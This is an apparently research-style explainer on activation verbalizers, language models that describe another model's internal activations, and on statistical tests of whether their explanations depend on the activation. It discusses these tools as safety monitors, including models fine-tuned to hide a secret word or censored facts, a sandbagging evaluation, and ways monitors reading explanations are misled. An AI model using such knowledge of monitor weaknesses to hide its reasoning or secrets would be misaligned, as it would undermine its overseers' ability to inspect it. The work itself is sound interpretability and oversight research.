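# Measuring how much an activation verbalizer depends on its input

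## Activation verbalizers, their language prior, and what dependence means

An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns another language model's internal activations into text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, published general methods of this kind in 2024. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a verbalizer to help diagnose safety-relevant behavior in its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Verbalizers are appealing because activations are long lists of numbers, and a verbalizer describes them in sentences. But because a verbalizer is itself a fluent language model, it can write a plausible description whether or not it has decoded the activations, and a reader can't tell which from the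 description alone.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, usually a few thousand numbers long. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer adds something at every position, which it computes from that position and the ones before it:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + contribution of layer ℓ

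After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model it comes from is the target model, and the text that model was processing is the source text.

Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions, so a single activation late in a passage can hold a compressed account of much that came before it. It can also hold information the passage never states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Their verbalizer's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit, and when they pushed the activation there toward "mouse", the rhyme in the model's next line changed about half the time. Auditors hope to read plans like this because a model doesn't have to write them down.

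Older tools give much less than a verbalizer does. The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it makes most likely. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes the top thirty. The reader has to interpret that list, whereas a verbalizer also supplies the interpretation, which is influenced by its language prior.

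### How an activation gets into a verbalizer

The simplest method needs no training. In *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), the researcher runs the target model on the source text and saves one activation. The researcher then runs a model, often the same one, on a different prompt, replaces the vector at one position in a chosen layer with the saved activation, and lets the computation continue. With the activation in place of X, the prompt "The capital of X is" elicits one attribute, while "Tell me facts about X" elicits a description. Using a prompt for a description, the researchers tested activations of the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successively higher layers. The output named Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only at later layers Alexander.

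If the two models differ, a learned mapping can first convert the activation into the second model's format. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read activations from a 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one and got more expressive descriptions. They also warn that the layers after the patch can add information that the activation lacks. But the second run never sees the source text, so a detail specific to that text must have come through the activation or been a lucky guess.

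Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, arrived at nearly the same procedure by asking the model to repeat or summarize a message and putting the activation where the message should be. In their main experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the prompt contained five copies of a placeholder token, and they replaced all five with the activation at layer 3. They also wrote the first words of the verbalizer's explanation themselves, using a phrase that introduces a summary.

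A frozen model was not trained on inserted activations. An activation from a deep layer does not resemble what normally arrives at layer 3, and it resembles a token embedding even less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an untrained copy of the target model produced nonsense when they fed it activations as embeddings. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, addresses this by fine-tuning the verbalizer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method collects activations while the target model processes a prompt designed to embed some attribute, such as a persona, has another language model write questions and answers about that attribute, and trains the verbalizer to produce the answer from the activations and the question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*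 that LatentQA also uses a larger input, inserting the activations of every token at one layer, while Patchscopes and SelfIE insert only one activation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this into a general question-answering tool. The prompt for an Activation Oracle gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then a question mark as placeholder for each activation, then a question in ordinary English, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. At layer 1 of the oracle, each activation *v* changes the vector *h* at its placeholder as follows:

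h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales the activation to the length of the vector already at the placeholder, keeping the activation's direction, and adds the two. The activation's original length is lost, and the placeholder's vector remains part of the sum. Karvonen and colleagues chose adding over replacing because replacement made the vectors grow excessively during training.

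Their training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Others are yes/no questions drawn from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critical study from the MATS research program, reports that this prediction task accounts for roughly 600,000 of the million examples, so Activation Oracles are trained mostly to recover nearby text.

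Another variant puts a trained adapter between the two models. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the adapter converts one activation into a series of "soft tokens", vectors placed before the question at the embedding layer as if they were words. One verbalizer can then serve several target models, each with its own adapter. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses an adapter, which expands a single activation into 64 soft tokens.

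The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses a fixed prompt that contains no question. The prompt describes the verbalizer as a researcher studying activation vectors, marks a slot with a special token between two tags, and requests an explanation consisting of four or five short snippets. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of the special token. In the open-model versions the constant is large, near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, and the researchers suspect that a longer vector is better preserved through the verbalizer's early layers. They first fine-tuned the verbalizer to reproduce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the source texts, and then trained it jointly with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the explanation.

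### Where else the words can come from

Whatever the route in, the verbalizer writes its explanation one token at a time. Let *h* be the activation, *q* the question or fixed prompt, and *z* the explanation. The probability of the whole explanation is a product over its tokens:

p(z | h, q) = p(z₁ | h, q) · p(z₂ | h, q, z₁) · p(z₃ | h, q, z₁, z₂) · …

Every factor includes the activation *h* and the prompt, and from the second token onward it also includes the prefix, the part of the explanation already written. The verbalizer's learned weights determine how it uses these inputs. The formula doesn't require the output to depend on *h*. A verbalizer that ignored its activation would satisfy the formula just as well and would write equally good English. The prior is what the verbalizer tends to write regardless of which activation it receives.

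*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a case where the prior seems to have determined the verbalizer's answers. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model arithmetic problems and made it answer without written working. They passed its activations to the released Activation Oracle and asked what number the model was about to produce. For four problems whose true answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle answered "the number 10" every time. When the question was reworded to ask whether the model was planning to answer, the oracle gave 12 for two of the problems and 123456789 for another. It kept giving the same numbers even for 1+1. Rewording the question changed the answer more reliably than changing the arithmetic did.

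This case does not prove that the oracle ignored its input. The activations it received may not have contained the answer, in which case no method could have recovered it from them. The researchers also note that the oracle may have had a constant bias toward 10 while still ranking the right number high among its other candidates, which they did not check. If the matching activation raised the probability of "909" from one in a million to one in fifty, for example, the oracle would be responding to its input but would still print 10. The case does show that a confident, specific answer can be useless as a report on the target model, and that someone who saw only one of the four answers could not have known it was useless.

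The later paper *Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the oracles' training data so that the questions can be answered from the activations and are harder to answer by copying nearby text. It finds modest but significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness.

The 10 has no obvious origin. In other cases researchers have traced the wrong words to a source, and the best documented source is the verbalizer's own knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up attributes, such as a home country and a favorite food, and trained target models on their biographies. In one version they shuffled the attributes, so that a name no longer hinted at the country or the food. When a verbalizer read activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped pairings better than the facts the target had learned. They then trained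 the verbalizer, but not the target, on fictional people with fictional attributes. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero when reading the target's activations. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck explains part of that, but even the lucky guesses came from the verbalizer, because the target had never been trained on those values.

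Ordinary facts can't be used this way. Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model, so both models have learned that the United States uses the dollar, and a correct answer doesn't show which one supplied it.

A verbalizer can also add knowledge of its own by inference. In Anthropic's example, a target model has registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An Activation Oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Its answer would then depend on the activation and might be correct about the user, but it would misdescribe what the target model had worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that an NLA could do the same. This problem is harder than the case of the number 10 because a test that only checks whether the answer responds to the activation won't catch it.

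The question also supplies material for the verbalizer's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and tested one on a query about bypassing electronic locks, as part of an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberately giving a poor answer). The oracle replied with a theory about memorable brand names. They also found that simple rewordings could shift an oracle's scores by ten percent in either direction. If a question names a hypothesis, such as whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, the verbalizer can simply agree with it. Zhao and colleagues also object that when one model reads the activation and answers the question in a single step, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading or the answering failed.

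How much of the answer a verbalizer can infer from the question alone depends on the type of question. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a control that keeps the fine-tuned verbalizer but removes the activation's soft tokens. This control still scored well above the untrained model on classification-style questions, because training had taught it the format and the usual answers. It scored far below the full system on questions about specific facts and on summaries of the text. A good score on yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence that a verbalizer is using the activation.

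A verbalizer can also predict words from the prefix, the text it has already written. Chen and colleagues describe an explanation reading "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have encoded that whole claim or only the mountain, because any language model can finish the sentence after "Mount Everest" without seeing the activation. They proposed scoring each word by how much the activation raises its probability, which is one of the measures an auditor can still use. A longer explanation has more words that could come from the prefix alone, and an NLA may write some 500 tokens about a single vector.

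An NLA is not given a question to draw on, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count as an advantage, but its prior is still visible. The first round of training used summaries that Claude wrote as short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, and the NLA kept that style to the end of training. The prompt for those summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where the text broke off. The researchers acknowledge that this introduced biases of an unknown kind, which they did not study carefully.

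A verbalizer needs its language prior to write grammatical sentences, so the prior is not a defect to remove. Words like "the" can come from the prior, but an auditor needs to know where the words that carry a claim came from.

### The comparison with machine translation

The same difficulty arose earlier in machine translation. A neural translation system translates a source sentence *x* into *y* one token at a time, with each token's probability given by p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y). Apart from the question, the verbalizer's formula is the same, with the activation in place of *x*. Translation systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence that is unrelated to the source. A common hypothesis is that the system has stopped using the source and is continuing its own output as an ordinary language model would. Translation researchers have therefore developed ways to measure how much the source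 and the earlier tokens each contribute to a prediction.

The parallel with translation is close enough that Ghandeharioun and colleagues write of "translating" a model's representations. The source sentence corresponds to the activation, and the translation so far corresponds to the explanation so far. A detached hallucination is a translation whose content has little or nothing to do with its source sentence. It corresponds more loosely to a confabulation, which is a specific claim in an explanation that the source text contradicts or does not support.

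Most known confabulations are not detached from their source, so that last pairing needs care. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. They found this to be the usual pattern, with an invented detail that fits the correct theme. The Activation Oracle critique has examples both close to the source and far from it. When the model was working on a problem about arranging plates around a table, the oracle's answer mentioned arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a stock exercise in the same branch of mathematics. When the problem was about melting ice cubes, the answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. Only the fish and the eggs resemble a detached hallucination. A test for detachment would flag them but could easily pass the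 chronicle, since a passage on another subject would have produced a different explanation.

The comparison also fails in other ways that limit what an auditor can borrow from translation. In a twenty-word source sentence, a measuring method can assign credit to each word, and a reviewer can point to the word that went untranslated. A verbalizer often has only a single vector as input. LatentQA and Activation Oracles accept several, but each vector already blends everything that came before it in the text. An auditor can ask how much the activation contributed to a word in the explanation, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA cannot show which part of the activation contributed.

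Translation researchers also compare outputs with reference translations written by people, but nobody has written the correct English rendering of an activation. The source text is a poor substitute because the activation may have lost much of it and may contain results that the target model has added, like the rhyme on "rabbit". The summaries that Claude wrote for the NLA are no better, since Claude wrote them from the text without seeing the activation.

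No one can read activation vectors, so an auditor can't check a verbalizer's explanation against its source the way a bilingual reader checks a translation against the original. The auditor has to rely instead on the source text, the target model's later behavior, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property in activations. Because of this limit, the definition of confabulation covers only claims that can be checked against the source text. If an explanation includes the claim that the target model suspects it is taking a test, the text may offer no evidence either way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no observable ground truth for such claims.

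A verbalizer is also at a disadvantage because it has more opportunities than a translation system to rely on prior knowledge. The source text normally determines what a translation should contain, so a translation system has little need for what it knows about the world. A verbalizer has many opportunities to use such knowledge when it answers a question about a model, and it often shares that model's training.

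### Dependence, information, reach and truth

People who ask whether a verbalizer works may be asking any of four questions. Does its output change when the activation changes? How much information about the activation does the output carry? Does the output contain anything that a reader of the source text would not already know? Is the output true? A verbalizer can do well on one and fail on another, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

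Dependence is how much the distribution of explanations changes when the activation changes. For a fixed question *q* and two activations *h* and *h′*, we can compare p(z | h, q) with p(z | h′, q) using the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no explanation in common. Averaging this distance over many pairs gives the verbalizer's dependence on that collection of activations. We define dependence over distributions because the most likely answer can stay the same while the probabilities change, as in the example of the number 10. Dependence is always relative to a question and a collection of activations. The oracle that failed at arithmetic still predicted neighboring tokens better than a text-only model did, so it does not ignore activations in general.

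Information asks how well someone could work backward from the explanation to the activation. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(H; Z) = average over h of KL[ p(z | h, q) ‖ p(z | q) ]

Here p(z | q) is the distribution of explanations averaged over all the activations, which is one way to define the prior precisely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Dependence is zero exactly when information is zero, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. For example, a verbalizer might have only two stock paragraphs, one for cheerful source texts and one for gloomy ones. Replacing a cheerful activation with a gloomy one would then change every word, yet the explanation would convey at most one bit about the activation. Identifying one activation among a million takes about 20 bits.

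A verbalizer reaches beyond the source text when it reports what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which is knowledge available from the model's internal states but not from prompting the model or reading its input. The target model computes its activations from the source text, so the text and the model's weights together determine everything in them, and anything beyond the text comes from the weights. Denamganaï makes a practical distinction between facts that the transcript settles and facts about the model's processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. He proves that an explanation can carry no more information about facts of the first kind than the activation does, and the activation no more than the transcript. An auditor who already has the transcript therefore learns nothing new about those facts from the explanation, but can use them to check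 the verbalizer.

A verbalizer can do well on many benchmarks without any such reach, by text inversion, which means recovering the source text from the activation and answering from that. Zhao and colleagues do this deliberately, using one model to reconstruct the text from a single activation and a separate model to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the pair scored 0.608 on questions about the gist and details of the text, against 0.492 for the best verbalizer that answers directly. The margin may be somewhat inflated, since the model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards. Still, when a system that answers only from reconstructed text scores highest, the benchmark cannot show that the other verbalizers report anything more than text.

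Judging whether an explanation is true requires specifying what each claim is about, because explanations mix claims about the source text with claims about the target model. Truth is also different from informativeness. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating the date and host of the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. "An award ceremony was held" is true but conveys little. A false version that names the wrong host may convey more about the activation, because it distinguishes this event from many others.

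Some simple imaginary verbalizers pull the four apart.

| Verbalizer | Dependence | Information | Beyond the source text? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a different code number for each activation | Complete | Singles out every activation | Nothing a reader can use | Makes no readable claim |
| Writes each time that the target model knows Paris is the capital of France | None | None | Yes, in content | Yes |
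| Writes a cheerful or a gloomy stock paragraph | Complete if the mood differs, otherwise none | One bit at most | No | Yes, as far as it goes |
| Prints the source text back | Nearly complete | High | No | Yes |

Denamganaï gives the idea of code numbers a precise form. Suppose the words in every explanation an NLA writes are relabeled by a consistent rule that, for example, swaps "reward" and "penalty" throughout. If the model that rebuilds activations first undoes the relabeling, it reconstructs them exactly as well as before, because every distinction between explanations has survived. But a person who read the relabeled text at face value would believe the opposite of what the original said about rewards. Measures of dependence and information therefore don't capture what words mean, and no score based on them alone can show that an explanation is readable or true.

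Actual NLAs show a similar gap, though private codes don't seem to be the main cause. Denamganaï gave automated monitors an NLA explanation and asked them to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones. He scored each monitor on a scale from its performance with shuffled evidence (0%) to a perfect ranking (100%). When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors of a Qwen model scored 58% to 74%. When the false accounts were fluent edits that changed one or two claims in the true one, a language-model judge reading the explanation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for a Gemma model. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. The explanations contained plenty of information about which activation they described, but little about whether a particular claim was true.

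The Paris verbalizer errs in the opposite direction, and a real verbalizer has made a similar error. The Activation Oracle critique includes tests on Qwen models that conceal facts about politically sensitive events in China. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and already encodes those facts. On each of three topics, it detected the concealment at least as often without an activation as with one, though there were only three questions per topic. Its answers went beyond the source text, and many were correct, but they were not evidence about the target model because they would have been the same if the target model had concealed nothing. The later paper version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, treats the oracle's own competence as a separate confound, alongside text inversion.

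This is why an audit should test dependence first, even though an auditor wants to know much more. Explanations that do not change with the activation carry no information about it, so any that are true are true by luck. Showing that they do change still leaves the other three questions open. Dependence is also more practical to test, because the auditor only has to substitute a different activation and does not need to know what the original contains.

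## Replacing the activation and comparing the explanations

The simplest test of dependence is to run the verbalizer twice with the same prompt and sampling settings but different activations, and check whether the explanation changes. Anyone who can run the verbalizer can do this, even without access to its weights or token probabilities. The hard parts are choosing the replacement activation and deciding how much the explanation must change to indicate dependence.

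### What to use as a replacement

| Replacement | What it takes away | What a changed explanation shows |
|---|---|---|
| None (the placeholder token stays as it is) | The whole activation | Having a vector in the slot makes a difference |
| Zero vector | The whole activation, and sometimes the placeholder's own embedding | The same, but with a stranger input |
| Corpus mean (the average of many activations) | Whatever is specific to this source text | The explanation draws on something that distinguishes this activation from the average |
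| Random vector of equal length | Everything except length | The vector's direction matters, and not only its size |
| Another input's activation | This text's content | The explanation depends on which text the target model read |
| A closely matched input's activation | The one detail in which the two texts differ | The explanation depends on that detail |

The quickest way to discredit an answer is to run the verbalizer without the activation. If it gives the same correct answer, that answer is no evidence about the target model. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* applied this control to the questions about censored events in China, and the oracle did at least as well without an activation.

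A changed answer is harder to interpret. In training, a verbalizer nearly always has a real activation in its slot, so it hasn't learned what to write when the slot is empty or holds noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never encountered an activation in that position. A trained verbalizer is just as unprepared for an empty slot. It could write the same stock paragraph for every real activation and gibberish for anything else. Its output would then change completely under the zero vector and the random vector, even though it conveys nothing about the real activations an auditor cares about.

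A verbalizer's output for an empty slot can also misrepresent its prior, because the verbalizer may guess differently when the slot is empty than when it is given a real activation it can't decode.

A random vector differs from real activations in more than its content. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that language models concentrate their largest activation values in a few coordinates that hardly depend on the input. Real activations therefore share a large common part that a random vector almost entirely lacks. The corpus mean keeps this part, so it is the artificial replacement closest to real activations, but no text produces exactly that vector either.

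Verbalizers can sometimes explain artificial vectors sensibly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the released NLAs for four open models vectors built by word arithmetic, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the word that completes the analogy. They often named the two added words as well, but almost never the subtracted one. The explanations therefore reflected the arithmetic, even though no source text had produced the vectors. This may have worked partly because adding two activations and subtracting one leaves exactly one copy of whatever all activations share. A plain difference between two activations cancels the shared part, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues expected such differences to be harder for an NLA to read.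 An auditor usually can't know in advance which artificial vectors a verbalizer will handle sensibly.

Some of the replacements also mean different things for different types of verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracle rescales the activation to the length of the placeholder's own vector before adding it. A zero vector can't be rescaled, because that would require dividing by zero. If the auditor changes the code to add nothing, the zero vector and no activation become the same test. The rescaling also gives all nonzero replacements equal length automatically. In an NLA, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, so a zero vector erases that embedding, while leaving the activation out preserves it. A report that mentions only "a run without the activation" is therefore ambiguous.

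For these reasons, swapping in another real activation is the safer default. Both inputs are then of the kind the verbalizer was trained on, so a change in the explanation must come from a difference between them. The two activations should come from the same layer and from similar positions in their texts. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations at generic positions mostly described the local text format. If one activation comes from a formatting marker and the other from the middle of a sentence, the explanations may differ because of position alone.

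Position can also make a swap meaningless. Later tokens don't affect an activation, so if two conversations open with the same system prompt, their activations are identical until the user's messages differ. An auditor who swapped activations from before that point would be replacing a vector with an identical one, and might wrongly conclude that the verbalizer ignores its input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran 20 prompts per model and note that the positions before the user's message gave the same vector every time, so at those positions the 20 prompts only repeated a single test.

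### Comparing the change with ordinary variation between runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their NLA's explanations at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the probability the model gives it. Two runs on the same activation therefore produce different texts, often with different details. This means the explanation will almost certainly change after a swap, even if the verbalizer ignores its activation. The auditor has to show that explanations of different activations differ more than repeated explanations of one activation do.

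To do this, the auditor runs the verbalizer several times on each activation and chooses a distance between texts. The distance might be the share of content words that two explanations do not have in common, or the distance between their embeddings in a separate model. The quantity of interest is:

excess = average distance between activations − average distance within activations

The following numbers are invented. Two verbalizers each explain activations A and B three times. The distance between two explanations runs from 0 if they have the same content to 1 if they have nothing in common.

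| Invented verbalizer | Runs on A compared | Runs on B compared | A compared with B | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

P's explanations of A differ from one another almost as much as they differ from its explanations of B, so there is no sign that P depends on which activation it receives. Q's explanations are twice as far apart when the activation changes as when it stays the same. An auditor who took only one explanation of each activation might think the two verbalizers equally responsive, because the distance between the explanations of A and B would be about 0.60 for both.

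Three runs per activation are too few to draw a conclusion from a single pair. To check whether an excess could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels A and B among the six explanations and recompute it. Six explanations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten. Five runs per activation allow 126 splits. Using many pairs of activations is better still, because dependence is an average over a collection and one pair may be unusually easy or hard.

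An alternative is greedy decoding, which removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Repeated runs are then identical, so any change comes from the swap. But a tiny shift in probability near the beginning can change the rest of the text, which exaggerates the effect of the swap. Greedy decoding can also hide an effect, as it might with the oracle that kept outputting 10.

Agreement between repeated runs can be misleading too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes methods that sample several answers and treat their agreement as a sign of confidence, or keep only the answers that agree often enough. An oracle that always answered 10 would show perfect agreement, whatever activation it was given. Agreement between runs on one activation is evidence of dependence on the input only if the answers for other activations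 differ.

Before replacing any activations, an auditor can run a check that takes much less work: counting how many explanations are exact copies of explanations for other inputs. Zhao and colleagues report this rate for the model that reconstructs source texts from activations. They counted every output that matched the output for at least one other input, ignoring capitalization and spacing. In their main comparison the rate was at most 0.004, or about six outputs in a test set of 1,560. A high rate on long free descriptions would suggest that the verbalizer is reciting stock text. The rate is not informative for yes/no questions, because many inputs share an answer.

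A low rate of identical outputs proves very little, since changing one word makes a copy count as unique. After further training, more than half of the same system's outputs for one target model consisted largely of repeated phrases, yet only one in a thousand was identical to another.

### Swapping between near-identical sources

Even a clear excess may reflect only a broad property of the text, such as its topic. The imaginary verbalizer with one cheerful and one gloomy paragraph would do well on swaps between cheerful and gloomy texts. To find out whether an explanation carries details, the auditor needs source texts that differ in one detail and a comparison that can detect that difference. Distances between texts are often too crude for this. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, so a distance based on vocabulary would be zero.

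Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use this pair to illustrate a measure that they call hard-negative separation. A hard negative is a wrong candidate that closely resembles the right one. They took texts from 12 classification datasets, matched each with a text that used similar words, and wrote one question for each pair that the two texts answer differently, such as "Who lent the book?" This gave 658 pairs. An NLA explained the activation at the last token of each text, before the target model had seen any question. A separate language model, the judge, then chose between the two answers after reading only an explanation. With *y* as the right answer for a text:

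separation = log [ p(y | explanation of that text) / p(y | explanation of the paired text) ]

The score is in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the explanations include only the fact that someone lent a book, since the judge then can't choose between Alice and Bob, and positive if they include who lent it to whom. The researchers scored every question with the two answers in both orders to cancel any preference the judge had for one position.

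This measure largely keeps random variation between runs from looking like dependence on the activation. If a verbalizer ignored its activation, it would draw the explanations of both texts from the same distribution, so its separation would average zero no matter how much its runs varied. The auditor still needs enough pairs to estimate the average reliably.

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and measured separation during training. It was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after supervised training on summaries and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates of training on reconstruction. This means the right explanation at first made the right answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did, and later about three to eleven times as probable. The NLAs had come to depend on finer details of the input, but unsupported claims also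 became more common during the same training.

The researchers split the separation into two parts by asking the judge the same questions with no explanation:

gain = log p(y | explanation of that text) − log p(y | no explanation)

penalty = log p(y | no explanation) − log p(y | explanation of the paired text)

The separation combines the gain from the matched explanation with the penalty from the wrong one, and most of it was penalty. The gain rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats, while the penalty rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats. Lek and colleagues caution that a larger separation can come from more useful matched explanations, more misleading hard negatives, or both.

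The design of the test can explain this result without assuming that training mainly made the explanations misleading. Each explanation appears twice, once with its own text and once as the hard negative for the other text in the pair. Let *p* be the probability that the judge, after reading an explanation, gives to the correct answer for that explanation's own text. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance, or one half. The explanation therefore contributes log(2*p*) to the gain when it appears with its own text and −log(2(1 − *p*)) to the penalty when it is the hard negative.

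| p | Contribution to gain | Contribution to penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 3.22 | 3.89 |

The gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because a probability that starts at one half can at most double, but the penalty has no upper limit. The more clearly an explanation states who lent the book, the more it will mislead a judge who believes it describes the other text. Accurate, detailed explanations would therefore produce a large penalty, so a large penalty isn't a sign of deterioration.

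Because the separation has no upper limit, a minority of very clear explanations can dominate the average. Suppose half of the explanations reach *p* = 0.98 and the other half contain nothing relevant to the question. The average separation would be 1.95 nats, well within the range that Lek and colleagues report for trained NLAs. An auditor should therefore also report how many pairs have a separation near zero.

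The questions in this test are about the source texts, so a verbalizer that printed its source text would get an excellent score. The pairs are also less demanding than the example suggests, because the researchers matched texts by similar wording, and most such pairs will differ in more ways than who lent what to whom.

### Counting words that should not appear

An auditor is often looking for one particular thing, such as a secret that the target model has learned to keep. A word for it may appear in the explanations only because the verbalizer uses that word whatever activation it is given. The auditor can check this by searching for the same word in explanations of unrelated activations.

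Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play a guessing game, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. Each of four original models had twenty fine-tuned versions, each with a different secret word. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same neutral prompts, subtracted one activation from the other at each position, and had the original model's NLA describe the difference four times. They recorded the results in a matrix with a row for each fine-tuned model and a column for each secret word. Each cell holds the percentage of that model's difference vectors for which at least one of the four explanations contained the column's word.

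The diagonal of the matrix shows how often the NLA found the right word, and the other cells show how often it gave a false positive. False positives were rare for most words. But with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared for 40% of the vectors from models that were hiding some other word. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent. Both words had been among the NLA's apparent successes, but the false positives show that it would have written "book" fairly often whatever the secret was.

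The 40% counts cases where at least one of four explanations contains "book", so it overstates how often a single explanation does. If each explanation had the same independent chance of containing the word, that chance would need to be only about 12% to produce the 40%. An auditor who reads four explanations and looks for any mention will still find the word 40% of the time.

Reading down one column of the matrix amounts to a swap test with nineteen replacements and one word as the outcome. If the word's rate is high in every row, changing the activation hardly affects whether it appears, so the auditor learns little from seeing it. A word's value as evidence depends on the ratio of its rate where it is correct to its rate elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the NLA wrote one word for 60% of the right model's vectors and 40% of the others, and a second word for 20% and 1%. The first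 word would be one and a half times as likely to appear when correct, and the second twenty times as likely, so a word with a much lower hit rate can be far better evidence. Li and colleagues applied similar logic when they scored verbalizers against labels that should have been wrong.

A high column doesn't prove that the word comes from the prior alone. All twenty models had learned the same game, so their difference vectors probably have something in common, and the NLA may have been describing that common part as "book". The vectors were also unlike the single activations it was trained to read. Adding rows for models fine-tuned on something unrelated, and for ordinary activations, would help separate these possibilities. In either case, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude, an auditor should compare explanations of one fine-tuned model with explanations of others before interpreting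 them.

The matrix also needs recomputing whenever someone retrains the verbalizer. The researchers trained the Qwen NLA further, with a bonus for naming the right secret word. On seven models it had not trained on, the rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while false positives mostly stayed below 2%. It had therefore learned to read the differences better and wasn't just listing more nouns. But its bias toward particular words had also changed. Before this training, it wrote "leaf" about 5% of the time for every one of those models. Afterwards, it no longer did this, but it wrote "snow" for several of them, up to 12.6% of the time.

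A smaller bonus produced a failure that this matrix can't detect. After one pass through the training data, nearly all explanations contained words about hints, secrets and guessing, at almost every position. Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that this NLA was describing the guessing game regardless of its input. Every model in the matrix does play the game, so each such explanation would count as correct. Detecting the failure requires an activation from a model with no secret to hide.

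Torrielli and colleagues carried out a cleaner version of the comparison on ordinary activations, without subtracting anything. They gave the same prompts to three models hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow", and none of the prompts contained any of these words. The NLA named the right model's word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the shared text and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, text inversion can't explain the difference, which must have come from what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. This is stronger evidence than a swap between two different texts could provide, but it covers only three words, which don't include "book" or "song".

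Counting words can also underestimate how much a verbalizer depends on its input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues acknowledge that their matching misses paraphrases. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle may give the right word a fair probability, or print a close associate, without printing the word. The matrix would record a zero in either case.

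## Measuring the activation's contribution in log-probability

Counting words in sampled explanations misses any effect too small to change what the verbalizer prints. An auditor who has the verbalizer's token probabilities can measure these effects directly. In an invented example, the right activation raises the probability of "909" from one in a million to one in fifty. The gain is log 20,000, or 9.9 nats, even though the oracle still prints 10.

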